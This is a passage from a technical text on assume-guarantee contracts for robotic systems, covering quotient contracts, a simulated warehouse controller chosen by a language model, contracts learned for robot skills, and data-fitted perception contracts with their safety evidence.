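The least demanding contract has the smallest assumption and the largest guarantee these conditions allow, because a builder then has to handle the fewest environments and may produce the most behaviours. The smallest assumption the third condition allows is A ∩ G₁. The first condition confines G′ to runs in G or outside G₁, and the second confines it to runs in A₁ or outside A. Because both contracts are saturated, the intersection of these two sets is the guarantee above.

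The missing component may assume everything the system assumes, and also that its neighbours satisfy their contracts. It must guarantee what the system guarantees and ensure that its neighbours' assumptions hold.

### Finding what a library of missions lacks

If the existing components assume nothing, the quotient contains only the part of the job that they leave undone. Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues (2022), in *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning*, use the quotient this way for a robot that patrols a store. The robot must keep alternating forever between the front and the back, starting at the front. Their tool, CR³, has a library of contracts, each with a controller that meets it, and searches for the combination closest to the mission. The best match here combines a contract for repeatedly visiting a spot at the front with a similar one for a spot at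 the back, but neither contract fixes the order of the visits.

The quotient of the mission by this pair assumes that the robot keeps returning to both spots and guarantees the full ordered patrol. CR³ then searches a second library for a contract that refines the quotient. It finds one meant to fix the order of the visits without requiring the visits themselves. Composing this contract with the two patrols completes the mission. If no library held such a contract, the designer could give the quotient to a supplier as a specification.

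CR³ can also change the mission to fit the library, using two other operations, separation and merging. In one example, the mission requires the robot to greet a person in the same time step it detects them, but the library only has a greeting that comes one step later. The tool rewrites the mission to allow the later greeting. By default, it prefers this kind of repair whenever the library covers at least 80 percent of the mission's locations, sensors and actions.

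A late greeting does little harm, but the same rule could weaken a safety requirement. Suppose the kitchen mission requires the hob to be off within 60 seconds, and the only hob skill in the library takes five minutes. The requirement and the skill refer to the same hob and action, so their similarity score would be high, and the tool would relax the deadline by default. A designer would have to review each repair. Mallozzi and colleagues illustrate the method with small examples like these and leave a large case study to future work.

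### What "carry" owes the perception module

Suppose now that the robot maker needs a "carry" skill to go with the perception module from the grasping example. Two contracts are fixed:

- System: if nobody touches the bowl, then within 60 seconds it stands on the table with its base at least 3 cm from the edge.
- Perception: if the arm moves at no more than 0.2 m/s, the reported positions are wrong by at most 1 cm.

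The formula lets "carry" assume that nobody touches the bowl and that the perception module satisfies its contract. In return, "carry" must guarantee the bowl's final position and keep the arm at or below 0.2 m/s. The speed limit enters the quotient through A₁, the perception module's assumption, and does not appear in the system's contract.

If several components are already in place, with assumptions α₁ to αₖ, the missing component must guarantee the system's promise and all of these assumptions. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) call the duty to guarantee each assumption a preservation obligation.

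For runs in which nobody touches the bowl, the quotient gives three cases.

| Arm within 0.2 m/s | Error within 1 cm | Position of "carry" under the quotient |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | It must put the bowl down at least 3 cm from the edge |
| yes | no | It owes nothing, because perception has broken its contract |
| no | either | It has broken its contract |

The last row closes the gap from the grasping example, in which the arm moved fast and the images blurred, but each failure released the other component from its guarantee. Under the quotient, "carry" may assume only that perception is accurate *while the arm is slow*. If the arm is fast, that assumption still holds because it covers only slow movement, so "carry" is at fault.

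A maker who writes down only the mission would leave out the speed limit. A skill that swings the bowl across at 0.6 m/s would then pass every test in a simulator that supplies exact positions. In the kitchen, images blur at that speed, and the table's edge might appear 4 cm from its true position. A skill that aims to place the bowl 3 cm inside the edge could then leave it overhanging by 1 cm, even though perception satisfies its contract and the skill satisfies the one the maker wrote.

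The quotient can only pass on duties that someone has already written into a contract. In the original kitchen run, no contract mentioned the pan's handle, so no quotient would have included it. The quotient is more useful for the hob. If the system's contract requires the hob to be off within 60 seconds of pouring, and "switch hob" turns it off when called, then the quotient for the planner includes making that call in time, which was previously no component's duty.

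### Making the quotient usable

The guarantee for "carry" refers to the bowl's true distance from the edge, but the skill receives only the reported distance, so a designer has to rewrite the condition in terms of what the skill can observe. With an error of up to 1 cm, a reported distance of at least 4 cm ensures a true distance of at least 3 cm. The rewritten contract refines the quotient, so it is safe to hand over. It is also stricter, since it rejects a skill that aims for 3.5 cm and happens to succeed every time.

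Incer and colleagues make a similar trade-off in Pacti. It eliminates the signals that the missing component never sees, as it does for composites, so the result is a refinement that can be stricter than the exact quotient. In the braking example from *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, the target contract requires the car's speed one second ahead, in m/s, to be at most the distance to the obstacle, in metres, minus 1. The vehicle follows its speed command to within 0.5 m/s, so a missing supervisor keeps the car under this cap if it commands at most the distance minus 1.5. Under the formula, it must also satisfy the vehicle's assumptions, including a 3 m/s limit while the car is decelerating.

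Some of this work needs engineering judgement. Íncer Romeo and colleagues describe a car that follows another at a set distance, with a tolerance that depends on how accurately the states of both cars are known. The quotient gave a limit on this tolerance but not a way to meet it, so they suggested a wireless network that delivers the leading car's data with little delay.

They also define a more cautious contract, the lower quotient, for a component that delivers its neighbours' guarantees as well as its own. This contract would require "carry" to ensure accurate positions even if the perception module failed, perhaps by using its own sensor. A maker who doubts a learned perception module might accept this stricter requirement, because the ordinary quotient relies completely on the neighbours.

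### A warehouse robot with its controller missing

Damera and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated warehouse robot that was missing its local controller, the component that turns a planned path into speed and turning commands. A language model had to supply the controller. The robot had to drive a 12-metre route and stop within 0.10 m of a dock in at most 90 seconds, without exceeding 0.5 m/s or coming closer than 0.40 m to a worker who crossed its path. The other components were fixed, and contracts for three of them limited how fast the controller could turn the robot.

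| Fixed component | Part of its guarantee | Limit it assumes on turning |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reports are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the clearance to a person by at most 0.30 m | 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view |
| Localization | At rest, the position is within 0.05 m and the heading within 0.03 rad | 1.0 rad/s during the 2 seconds before every stop |
| Drive | The robot's movement follows the commands within stated tolerances | 1.0 rad/s |

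Each limit has a physical reason. For example, if the robot turns too fast, the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up, and perception misjudges where the person is. The localization limit could be hard to meet for a controller that doesn't know two seconds in advance when it will have to stop. A controller that never turns faster than 0.8 rad/s meets all three limits without having to predict its stops.

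The researchers had to establish these contracts before computing anything from them. They ran the fixed components in calibration episodes, which led them to change four bounds and repair the camera projection in perception. One correction concerned the heading estimate, which was accurate only at rest and lagged by up to 0.229 rad while the robot turned on the spot. An error left in one of these contracts would have carried over into the quotient.

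They then gave the language model one of three specifications:

- The derived requirement was the quotient, rewritten in terms of what the controller observes. It included the three turning limits.
- The mission-only requirement stated the mission and assumed ideal neighbours, whose reports are always exact and current.
- The plain-language task described the mission and the neighbours' bounds in words, including the turning limits. It left the designer to work out the safety margins.

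The derived requirement converts the 0.40 m clearance into a condition on the reported clearance. It adds 0.30 m for perception error and 0.02 m each for the tolerances on the robot's and the worker's movement, for a total of 0.74 m. It then adds the distance the robot and the worker may have covered since the observation. If the report is 0.40 seconds old, the robot is at full speed, and the worker approaches at up to 1.5 m/s, the reported clearance has to be about 1.6 m.

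### Why ideal stand-ins cannot expose the fault

Teams often test a controller before the rest of the robot is available, using simple programs as stand-ins for the neighbouring components. An idealised stand-in for perception reports the worker's exact position however fast the robot turns. It makes no assumptions about the controller's behaviour, so the test never shows what happens when the controller violates an assumption of the real perception component, such as a limit on turning speed.

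The researchers proved this observation. Given a controller that meets the quotient, they define a second one that behaves identically whenever every report is exact and current, but may do anything otherwise. A test with ideal stand-ins produces only exact and current reports, so both controllers get the same result in every such test, no matter how many runs it includes or which formula it checks. In the warehouse, where reports are late and slightly wrong, the second controller can drive into the worker.

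The second controller in the proof is defined only as a set of behaviours, and there may be no way to produce them by reacting only to past events. The researchers therefore also wrote a working controller by hand, following the literal wording of the mission-only requirement. It braked on the reported clearance with an extra allowance of 0.20 m, turned at up to 1.9 rad/s, and passed an early version of the mission-only tests. With the simulated robot's actual perception, localization and drive, it violated the clearance in all 30 episodes and touched the worker in 29.

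Given the proof, a tester has two remedies. The turning limits apply to the controller's own output, so even a test with ideal stand-ins can record the turning rate and reject a controller that exceeds the limits. The tester can also set the stand-ins to the worst values their contracts allow. The tests for the derived requirement used both remedies.

### Which designs passed

The language model had 27 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' workstation. They first asked it for a complete controller, and then for a governor, a smaller program that adjusts the commands of a standard route follower. It had up to six attempts at each and received counterexamples after failed tests. It did not write a controller or governor that passed under any of the three specifications. The researchers then let it choose from a menu of 384 ready-made governors with different settings.

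The tests covered 482 simulated scenarios. Of the 384 governors, the derived requirement admitted 12, and all 12 kept the system's contract when the neighbours performed as badly as their contracts permit. The mission-only requirement admitted 112, of which 88 broke the system's contract under the same conditions.

These figures reflect different tests as well as different specifications, because the mission-only tests used ideal stand-ins and the derived ones did not. The researchers identified the 88 unsafe designs by setting the neighbours to their permitted limits and checking the system's contract, which a team could do without computing a quotient. The derived requirement also rejected at least 12 of the 24 safe designs that the mission-only requirement admitted.

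The figures also don't show how often a language model would pick an unsafe design. Under the mission-only requirement, the model's first choice was safe. The researchers asked it to choose another 20 times, and three of those choices were unsafe. They further tested the first of the three, which had failed in only 8 of the 482 scenarios with the neighbours at their limits.

The model also chose a safe governor under the plain-language task, which listed all the neighbours' bounds, so this experiment gives no evidence that the formal notation led to a safer choice than a complete list in words. The notation's advantage is in producing the list, since an engineer who writes the task by hand can forget a limit or fail to update one when a neighbour changes.

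### Ordinary episodes and a hard one

The researchers ran four of the model's choices in the full simulation: one from the derived requirement, one from the plain-language task, and both the safe and the unsafe choice from the mission-only requirement. All four kept the system's contract in each of 30 ordinary episodes. Thirty successes limit the failure rate only loosely, and here they did not distinguish the unsafe design from the others. The plain-language choice missed the derived requirement's stricter margins in 9 episodes.

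The researchers then searched for a hard setting that still respected every contract. They put the localization error at its limit while the robot moved, pushed the error in the worker's reported position towards its limit, and had the worker cross at 0.6 m/s. In this setting the unsafe design violated the required 0.40 m clearance in 6 of 22 episodes, and once came within 0.14 m of the worker. The design chosen under the derived requirement stayed more than 1.4 m away, but it ran in only four episodes there. Because the researchers deliberately searched for a hard setting, 6 in 22 is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

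In these six violations, all the neighbours kept their guarantees. The unsafe design failed because it left too little margin for errors that the contracts allowed. An engineer could have prevented the violations without preservation obligations by working out the margin for those errors by hand.

The researchers also tested the obligations themselves, using a controller that spins at 1.2 rad/s and then holds still before the dock, which breaks the localization's assumption. It passed every mission-only test but failed every test of the derived requirement. In the full simulation, the spin engaged a lock in the localization in all 9 episodes. The robot then reported that it had docked while standing 0.26 m from the dock. The researchers' own reference controller docked correctly in the same episodes. Its first version turned at 1.9 rad/s and also passed the mission-only tests, but the derived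 requirement led the researchers to slow it down.

All of this was done in simulation, and the available governors were conventional code with a few adjustable settings. An engineer can cap the turning rate that such code commands by adding one line, but a learned policy has to be trained to stay within a speed or turning limit and then tested, unless another component enforces the limit.

### Changing a neighbour's contract

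When a supplier replaces a component, the quotient for its neighbours may change. Damera and colleagues examined this using the 288 governors that keep no memory of earlier steps, on an earlier set of 98 scenarios. They changed one bound at a time and counted how many governors were safe and how many each specification admitted.

| Neighbours' contracts | Safe designs | Exact quotient | Derived requirement | Mission-only requirement |
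|---|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Perception reports up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Perception reports up to 0.20 s old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position error at rest up to 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

In every case, the exact quotient admitted all the safe designs and no unsafe ones. The mission-only requirement admitted the same 120 designs each time, even when a coarser map left no safe design, because it assumes ideal neighbours regardless of the real ones. The derived requirement never admitted an unsafe design, but with slower perception it rejected all 12 safe ones. It rejected them because rewriting the quotient in terms of what the controller can observe requires assuming the worst case for every error and delay. If a team finds that the derived requirement admits no designs, that could mean that no safe design exists or that the margins are too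 cautious.

The method also works for other components. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the controller and asked the model to write the part of the perception component that combines camera detections with laser measurements to locate people. The quotient then required reports to be at most 0.40 seconds old and at most 0.30 m in error. This time the model wrote code that passed the tests, but on its first live run the system dropped a laser scan, which no test scenario had included. After the researchers added that event to the tests and the model rewrote the code, the system satisfied its contract in all 30 live episodes.

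## Contracts for learned skills: when they may start and what they bring about

We can use the quotient to work out what a missing skill must do only if the components already in place have contracts. But a trained "place pan" policy comes as a file of network weights, perhaps with a one-line description. Someone has to find out when the policy works and what state it leaves the kitchen in before the rules of refinement and composition can apply.

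Some researchers infer a contract for an already trained skill from trials. Others include the contract in training, so that the policy learns to predict its effects or to meet a stated requirement. Both approaches usually produce only a precondition and an effect, which is less than a full contract.

### Inferring a contract from trials

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, treat each skill as a sealed box. The robot can run it, can tell whether the run succeeded, and has camera images from before and after. There are no predicates at the start. GPT-5, a model that reads images and text, suggests what to try, invents predicates, and judges from the images whether each predicate is true. In the kitchen, one round would go like this:

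1. GPT-5 writes five sequences of skill calls, with instructions to break preconditions now and then. The software prefers sequences that contain rarely tried pairs of skills and that should produce a balance of successes and failures.
2. The robot runs the chosen sequence and records every call with its images and outcome. Suppose "place pan" succeeds on a clear ring and fails when a chopping board covers the ring.
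3. The software looks for contradictions. Both runs began with the pan in the gripper. If "gripper holds pan" is the only predicate so far, the precondition allows both runs, yet one failed. GPT-5 sees the two runs side by side and proposes a predicate that separates them, such as "ring is clear". The software also looks for a success and a failure with the same recorded effects, since the vocabulary then can't express what the success changed.
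4. The software adds the new predicate provisionally, relearns the preconditions and effects, and checks how many recorded runs the new model explains. It keeps the predicate if the share exceeds a threshold, which was 0.6 in simulation and 0.5 on real robots.
5. The software groups the runs by which predicates changed. Each group becomes an operator, the planning term for a precondition paired with an effect. The precondition is everything that was true at the start of every run in the group.

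Because of the last step, early preconditions tend to be too strong. If the soup was on the left in every successful run, "soup on the left" stays in the precondition until the skill succeeds with the soup somewhere else. One operator the method learned for cutting food has twelve conditions, including that three different movable objects are present. A human expert's version has four conditions.

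An assumption that is too strong makes a skill less useful, because the planner won't call it in kitchens where it would have worked. An assumption that is too weak is more dangerous, and a missing predicate is enough to make it too weak. Yang and colleagues also tested a planner that used their simulator's eight built-in predicates. These describe every possible state without ambiguity, but none means "nothing is on top of this", so the planner often tried to pick up items from underneath a stack.

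### What the soundness and completeness claims cover

Yang and colleagues call a model sound if carrying out any plan found with it leads to the state the model predicts. In their soundness theorem, they prove the weaker claim that every learned operator has at least one recorded run that began with its precondition met and ended with its effect. This is true by construction, since the method writes operators only from recorded runs.

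The pan's handle shows how much the two statements differ. Suppose the vocabulary already includes "handle inside edge", and in ten runs of "place pan" the handle ended up inside seven times and outside three times. Grouping by effect produces two operators. If no predicate separates their starting states, both have the same precondition, and a planner given the goal "handle inside edge" picks the operator with that effect. Recorded runs support both operators, so the theorem holds, but going by these runs, three plans in ten would leave the handle sticking out. The contradiction tests don't help, because they compare a success with a failure and all ten runs counted as successes. The robot experiments assume that skills are deterministic, which rules out chance but not a cause that no predicate captures, such as the angle at which the gripper holds the pan.

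The completeness theorem concerns how often the learned model is wrong. With n independent samples, the probability that its error rate is at most ε is at least

> 1 − |H| e^(−nε)

where |H| is the number of different models the method could express. An error here means that the model misjudges whether a skill can start in some state, or whether it can end in one. The bound therefore covers unsafe starts as well as missed opportunities, but only for runs drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

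A robot's data are a poor match for the theorem's conditions. Each run begins where the last one ended, and the software chooses what to try, so the samples are not independent. The proof also requires the learned model to fit every sample, which depends on GPT-5 finding a suitable predicate for each contradiction and reading it correctly from the images.

The required sample size is also impractical. In one experiment with a robot arm, five skills and six predicates gave 11 separate yes-or-no statements about the scene. For these figures and an error rate of 10 percent, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of more than 100 million runs. The robot was limited to 45 runs. The bound is loose, so the learned model may be much better than it implies, but tests are needed to show that.

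### How well the inferred operators worked

The main test took place in Robotouille, a grid-based kitchen simulation in which an agent assembles burgers. SkillWrapper had five rounds of 15 steps to learn its operators. The test set contained 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones that took up to 15 steps, and 10 that were impossible. ViLa, one of the baselines, uses no operators and queries a vision-language model for each action.

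| What guided the agent | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| Simulator's own predicates | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| ViLa | 46.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| SkillWrapper with random trials | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

The planner could try up to ten plans per problem, whereas a strictly sound model would need only one. Recognising impossible problems is also weak evidence of soundness, as the last row shows. With random trials, the method learned so few operators that it could hardly plan anything, so it rejected the impossible problems along with nearly all the others.

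On a real Franka arm with a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge, SkillWrapper learned from three small scenes and was then tested on a scene with all five objects. It solved 60.0 percent of the problems there, compared with 53.3 percent for the expert's operators and 6.7 percent for ViLa. It recognised only 66.7 percent of the impossible problems. Each figure comes from five problems and three runs. A two-armed robot that makes a peanut butter sandwich improved over five rounds and finished ahead of both baselines.

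The robots performed these skills using motion planning and replayed recordings, not learned policies. Those techniques probably give more repeatable results than a neural network would. How well the method works on a learned policy that sometimes fails, for example by dropping the pan, is still an open question.

### Training a skill to predict its own effects

The skills in Benedict Quartey's thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, output conditions along with their motions. They come from a method called PACTS, which is described in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026). PACTS builds on diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and turn them step by step into a motion that suits the current camera image. It adds a number for every predicate at every time step, giving the policy's confidence that the predicate will be true then. The network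 refines the motion and these numbers together, so if a sampled motion pushes a block in a particular way, the predicted outcome matches that push.

People still write the preconditions and effects by hand, and for the real robot they also mark the moments in each demonstration when a predicate changes. The policy learns to predict when these effects come true. At run time, a skill normally continues until the policy's predictions, rounded to yes or no, match the written effects. The planner then replans from the same predictions.

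The main test was PushBarrier, a two-dimensional task in which a robot presses a button to open a barrier and pushes two blocks to their goals. In the best of four configurations, PACTS had a reward of 1.00 and predicted the predicates with 93.8 percent accuracy, while a policy with a separately trained predictor had a reward of 0.83 and an accuracy of 79.4 percent. PACTS also had the highest average reward in the other three configurations, though each average is from only seven runs.

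Results were less favourable on two simulated 3D tasks, one in a kitchen and one preparing coffee. PACTS scored lower than the ordinary policy in three of four configurations, for instance 0.91 against 0.99, and its predicates were more accurate in only two. The researchers also had a real arm pack coloured cubes in combinations that no single demonstration had shown in full, but they give no success rate for it.

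The same network moves the arm and reports the result, so one error can affect both. If it mistakes a reflection for the ring, it may put the pan in the wrong place and still report "pan on hob". An independent check might catch the error, though the next camera image may also correct the report. In the simulators, the predictions matched the effects of the robot's actions almost perfectly, which is encouraging, but the policies had trained in those same environments.

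PACTS makes a prediction for every step of the motion, which a precondition and an effect do not provide. A designer could add the predicate "pan tilted more than ten degrees" and stop the skill as soon as the policy predicts it. The published system, however, uses its predictions only to check effects and to replan.

### Guessing a contract and correcting it

A language model can write the first draft of a skill's contract. In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) have one read the manual of the survival game Craftax and propose skills with preconditions and effects. The software discards skills that are unreachable or redundant, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each remaining skill by trial and error. The language model compares the first successful runs with its draft and may revise it. If the draft changes, training for that skill starts again.

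The language model is given the entire run because the first and last states alone can be misleading. Suppose a pickaxe needs three pieces of iron and the planner has collected two. Occasionally the policy finds a third piece nearby and succeeds, so the first and last states suggest that two are enough. Similarly, a "place pan" policy that pushes the chopping board off the ring before setting down the pan would seem to work without a clear ring.

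The corrections were large. The model's initial requirements for mining a diamond were 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, but 9, 5 and 1 were enough. With revision, the agent found a diamond in 88.2 percent of episodes, against 67.3 percent without it and 46.9 percent for the best baseline. Revision also uncovered requirements missing from the manual. To eat a plant, for example, the agent has to survive for about 600 steps while the plant ripens. Revision raised the success rate on that task from zero to above 90 percent.

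A contract can become wrong when the environment changes. When the researchers changed the game to require two pieces of iron for an iron pickaxe instead of one, diamond collection fell to 5.4 percent. Revising the specification brought it back to 86.1 percent.

Craftax reports the agent's inventory exactly, but a robot in a kitchen has no equivalent report. The training also directly checks only the effects that a skill should make true, not what the skill uses up or undoes. Those are checked indirectly, because the software trains whole chains of skills. An early skill loses reward if it makes later ones harder to complete, for example by collecting iron but leaving the agent badly hurt beside an enemy. This works somewhat like a preservation obligation, without anyone having to write one. If a protruding handle got in the way of "carry", the same kind of training would teach "place pan"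 to tuck it in. It would not teach the skill to protect the child, because a child's safety doesn't affect the reward for any later skill.

These effects are also not guarantees. SCALAR counts a skill as learned once it succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, although it trains the final goal of a chain to 99 percent. Focusing on stated requirements also had a drawback. The agent entered the dungeon in only 58.4 percent of episodes, while one baseline reached 96.5 percent. The baselines had learned fighting skills along the way, which no precondition in SCALAR required.

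### Reinforcement learning against a stated contract

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) write the contracts first, then train policies until the policies appear to meet them. Earlier reinforcement learning research had borrowed the ideas of assumption and guarantee but, as far as Klukas and Neary know, had not kept the full theory of composition.

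One approach represents a team's task as a chart of events, such as "yellow plate pressed", that lead from the start to the goal. A contract covers one or more events. It sets a time limit and a minimum probability of success for each, gives the probability of each possible next event, and tracks whether an event is still to come, due now or no longer needed. A policy satisfies the contract if it brings about the event within the time limit, with at least the required probability, from every state in which the preceding event could have left the environment.

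This condition is stricter than a precondition learned from samples. If "switch hob" comes after "pan on hob", its policy must work with the pan's handle in any position that "pan on hob" allows, including right in front of the knob. A vague effect for one skill makes the next skill harder to train, which gives the designer a reason to state the effect more precisely.

The worked example is a grid maze in which a knight, a king and a rook press plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. The algorithm assigns events to the pieces, trains the pieces, measures the results and reassigns the events. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded at the first plate in 1 percent of trials, so the algorithm switched the team to another route. By 2.75 million steps, every event on the new route had an estimated success rate of at least 98 percent. On three other gridworld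 tasks, the trained teams succeeded in all final evaluation episodes across five training runs. In a timing test, comparable methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train.

The policies were lookup tables, and no robot was involved. Klukas and Neary also note that their success rates are estimates from sampled starting states and don't certify the success rate from the worst state, which the contract refers to. The theory assumes that only one event is in progress at a time and that idle team members don't interfere. These assumptions avoid circular dependencies like the one between perception and grasping, but a kitchen robot needs both to run at once, and a child in the kitchen can't be assigned an idle policy.

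### Geometric contracts for skills that people define

The task is easier when people have designed the skills. In *ManiSkillFormer* (Yu, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026), people define basic skills such as grasp, rotate and release, and the order of the stages in each motion. A language model then fills in a "geometric contract", which states what perception must supply before the skill can run. The contract names points on the object and the direction the surface should face at those points. Other checks stop the robot if a condition such as "object in hand" fails before or after a skill.

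To pour from a cup, the robot has to grasp it and then rotate it. A grasp on the rim would work for lifting, but the robot would collide with itself during the rotation. Because a rotation comes next, the language model requests two opposite points on the side of the cup. In composition terms, it selects a grasp whose effect satisfies the rotation's precondition.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on a two-armed Galaxea robot. They compared it with versions that had no contract or wrote each skill's contract separately, and with MOKA, which uses a vision-language model to choose interaction points from marks on an image.

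| Task | Trials per method | With contracts | No contract | Separate contracts | MOKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 136 | 89.0% | 77.9% | 80.9% | 52.2% |
| Pour | 17 | 82.4% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Unscrew | 17 | 76.5% | 58.8% | 52.9% | 23.5% |
| Fold cloth | 17 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 52.9% | 58.8% |
| Press button | 17 | 76.5% | 70.6% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Eleven-step task | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

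On pick and place they also tested π0, a vision-language-action model, after training it further on 50 demonstrations per object category. It succeeded in 45.6 percent of trials. Most of the other rows come from few trials, and in pouring the difference was only 14 successes with joint contracts against 10 with separate ones. Still, the pattern makes sense, because separate contracts did worst where one skill's grasp had to suit the next skill's movement, and did as well as joint contracts where the task was a single press.

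Tools were an exception. For an Allen key, the contract specified a grasp at the centre of the handle, but the handle was slippery and the key heavy for the gripper, so the robot dropped it after picking it up. Without a contract, perception happened to return points near the end of the handle, which gave a firmer grip. Success on tools was 94.1 percent without a contract and 82.4 percent with one. A task can therefore fail even when perception satisfies the contract, because the contract can specify the wrong thing. An engineer can at least read the sentence about the handle's centre and change it, which is much harder to do with a preference encoded in a network's weights.

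### What "pan on hob" leaves out

The first contract for "place pan" had six clauses. A precondition and effect learned from images taken before and after each run could include some of them.

| Clause | Could the learned version include it? |
|---|---|
| The gripper holds the pan at the start | Yes, if trials without the pan fail |
| The ring stays clear | Only that it is clear at the start |
| Nobody else touches the pan | No, because a touch can come at any time during the run |
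| The pan never tilts more than ten degrees | No, because the pan can be level in both images |
| The pan ends up on the ring | Yes |
| The handle ends inside the edge of the worktop | Only if there is a predicate for it |

A trial of "place pan" with the handle sticking out counts as a success, so SkillWrapper never finds a contradiction that would lead it to add a predicate about the handle. A failure in another skill could lead it to add one. If the arm catches on the handle while carrying the bowl and "carry" fails, GPT-5 might propose "handle clear of the front edge" as a precondition for "carry". All skills share the same predicates, so the effects of "place pan" would then include this one too. But if the handle endangers only a passing child, no skill fails and SkillWrapper never adds the predicate.

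Someone who thinks of the child can add the predicate "handle inside edge" by hand, but the training data must include examples where it ends up true and examples where it ends up false. If the people giving demonstrations for PACTS always tuck the handle in, the label is true at the end of every example. The policy can then learn to predict "handle inside edge" whenever it lets go of the pan, regardless of where the handle is.

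Even the clauses that the learned version includes may cover more than the trials tested. "Gripper holds pan and ring is clear" admits every pan and every kind of light, while the evidence may come from one saucepan in a bright laboratory. If a household buys a heavy wok, the precondition is still true and the planner will call the skill. An engineer can reduce this risk by writing the limits of the trials into the assumption, for example by naming the pans the robot has handled. The contract may then understate what the skill can do, but the planner will no longer use it for untested pans.

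Planning operators also treat anything they don't list as unchanged, and SkillWrapper assumes that a skill affects only the objects named in the call. If "place pan" brushes the knob of the neighbouring ring and turns it on, the planner will still treat that ring as off. Preventing this error requires a frame condition for the knob and a way to check it.

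## Contracts for learned perception and guarantees stated as probabilities

A robot can check "pan on hob" only by looking up an entry in the object list, which the perception module produced from a camera image. If the entry is wrong, "place pan" may start on a blocked ring, and "carry" may report a delivery that never happened. Every other contract therefore depends on the one for perception. That contract is hard to write because the module is usually a neural network whose errors vary with the light, the steam and the angle of view.

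### A bound that varies with the true state

In the grasping example, perception guaranteed an error of at most 1 cm whenever the arm moved slowly. A single bound for the whole kitchen has to be loose enough for the worst view. A perception contract lets the bound vary with the state. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a map M from each true state x to the set M(x) of reports the module may make in that state. For a bowl in full view under the lamp, M(x) might contain all positions within 5 mm of the true one. For a bowl behind steam, it might contain all positions within 4 cm of the true one, or of a point slightly to its left if steam tends to shift the estimate that way.

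The map has to meet two conditions over a stated range of states and environments, where an environment is a setting of factors such as light and fog:

- Conformance: in every state x and every environment in the range, the module's actual report lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the robot would still meet its requirement if its reports were arbitrary members of M(x) at every step.

Widening the sets makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. If M allowed the reported table edge to be 20 cm off, perception would easily conform, but nobody could prove that "carry" keeps the bowl on the table. An engineer can't choose the right width from images alone, because correctness also depends on the controller and how the arm moves. A 4 cm error is harmless in the middle of the table but can tip the bowl off at the edge.

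If both conditions hold, the real robot meets its requirement. The proof uses the same step-by-step induction that resolved the loop between perception and grasping. At each step, M allows the actual report, so the analysis with M has already covered the next state. The range of states must include every state the robot can reach, but those states need not be known exactly beforehand. Li and colleagues start from a crude overestimate of them and use it to prove a much tighter result.

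### Fitting the contract to data

Nobody can read M off the network's weights, so Li and colleagues fit it to samples. They represent each set M(x) as a ball whose centre and radius depend on x. Their algorithm, DaRePC, works as follows:

1. It samples states and environments, runs the real perception code on them and records the reports.
2. It fits the centre by ordinary regression, which captures any systematic bias.
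3. It fits the radius by quantile regression, which finds a radius function that covers a chosen share of the samples, such as 91 percent.
4. It computes every state the system could reach if its reports came from M. If all of these states satisfy the requirement, the algorithm returns the contract and the range of environments.
5. If only some of them do, it divides the starting states into smaller groups, removes environments in which perception errs badly, and fits the contract again.
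6. If at some moment none of them do, it returns those starting states and environments as a counterexample.

The search always ends if the fitted contract approaches the actual reports as the range of environments shrinks, and if the system satisfies or violates its requirement with some margin.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples, with probability at least 1 − δ:

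> true share of conforming reports ≥ share in the samples − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

It takes about 34,500 samples to keep the last term to one percentage point with 99.9 percent confidence. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples were drawn, but DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples it then counts, so a check on fresh samples is more convincing.

### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

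Li and colleagues applied the method to two simulated flight systems that ran real perception code. In the first, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away and 120 m up, and has to stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position from them. In the second, a drone flies through a series of gates, using a filter that compares camera images with its predicted position.

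| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Target for conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Runs in accepted conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs in rejected conditions that violated it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

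Whether conditions were accepted for landing depended on the sun's angle as well as the brightness of the ambient light. At certain angles, normal daylight led to failures because glare hid the runway points, while much dimmer ambient light was acceptable because the sun made up for it. A hand-written assumption such as "enough light" would have got both cases wrong. When the researchers allowed a larger region of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it left the boxes.

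The safety proof requires every report to conform to the contract, but the conformance targets were only 90 and 70 percent. In the 30 successful landings, about 410 of 30,000 reports fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The proof's premise therefore did not hold in these simulations, and the evidence that the landings are safe comes from the 30 runs. One run left the region that the analysis computed as reachable, though it stayed inside the boxes.

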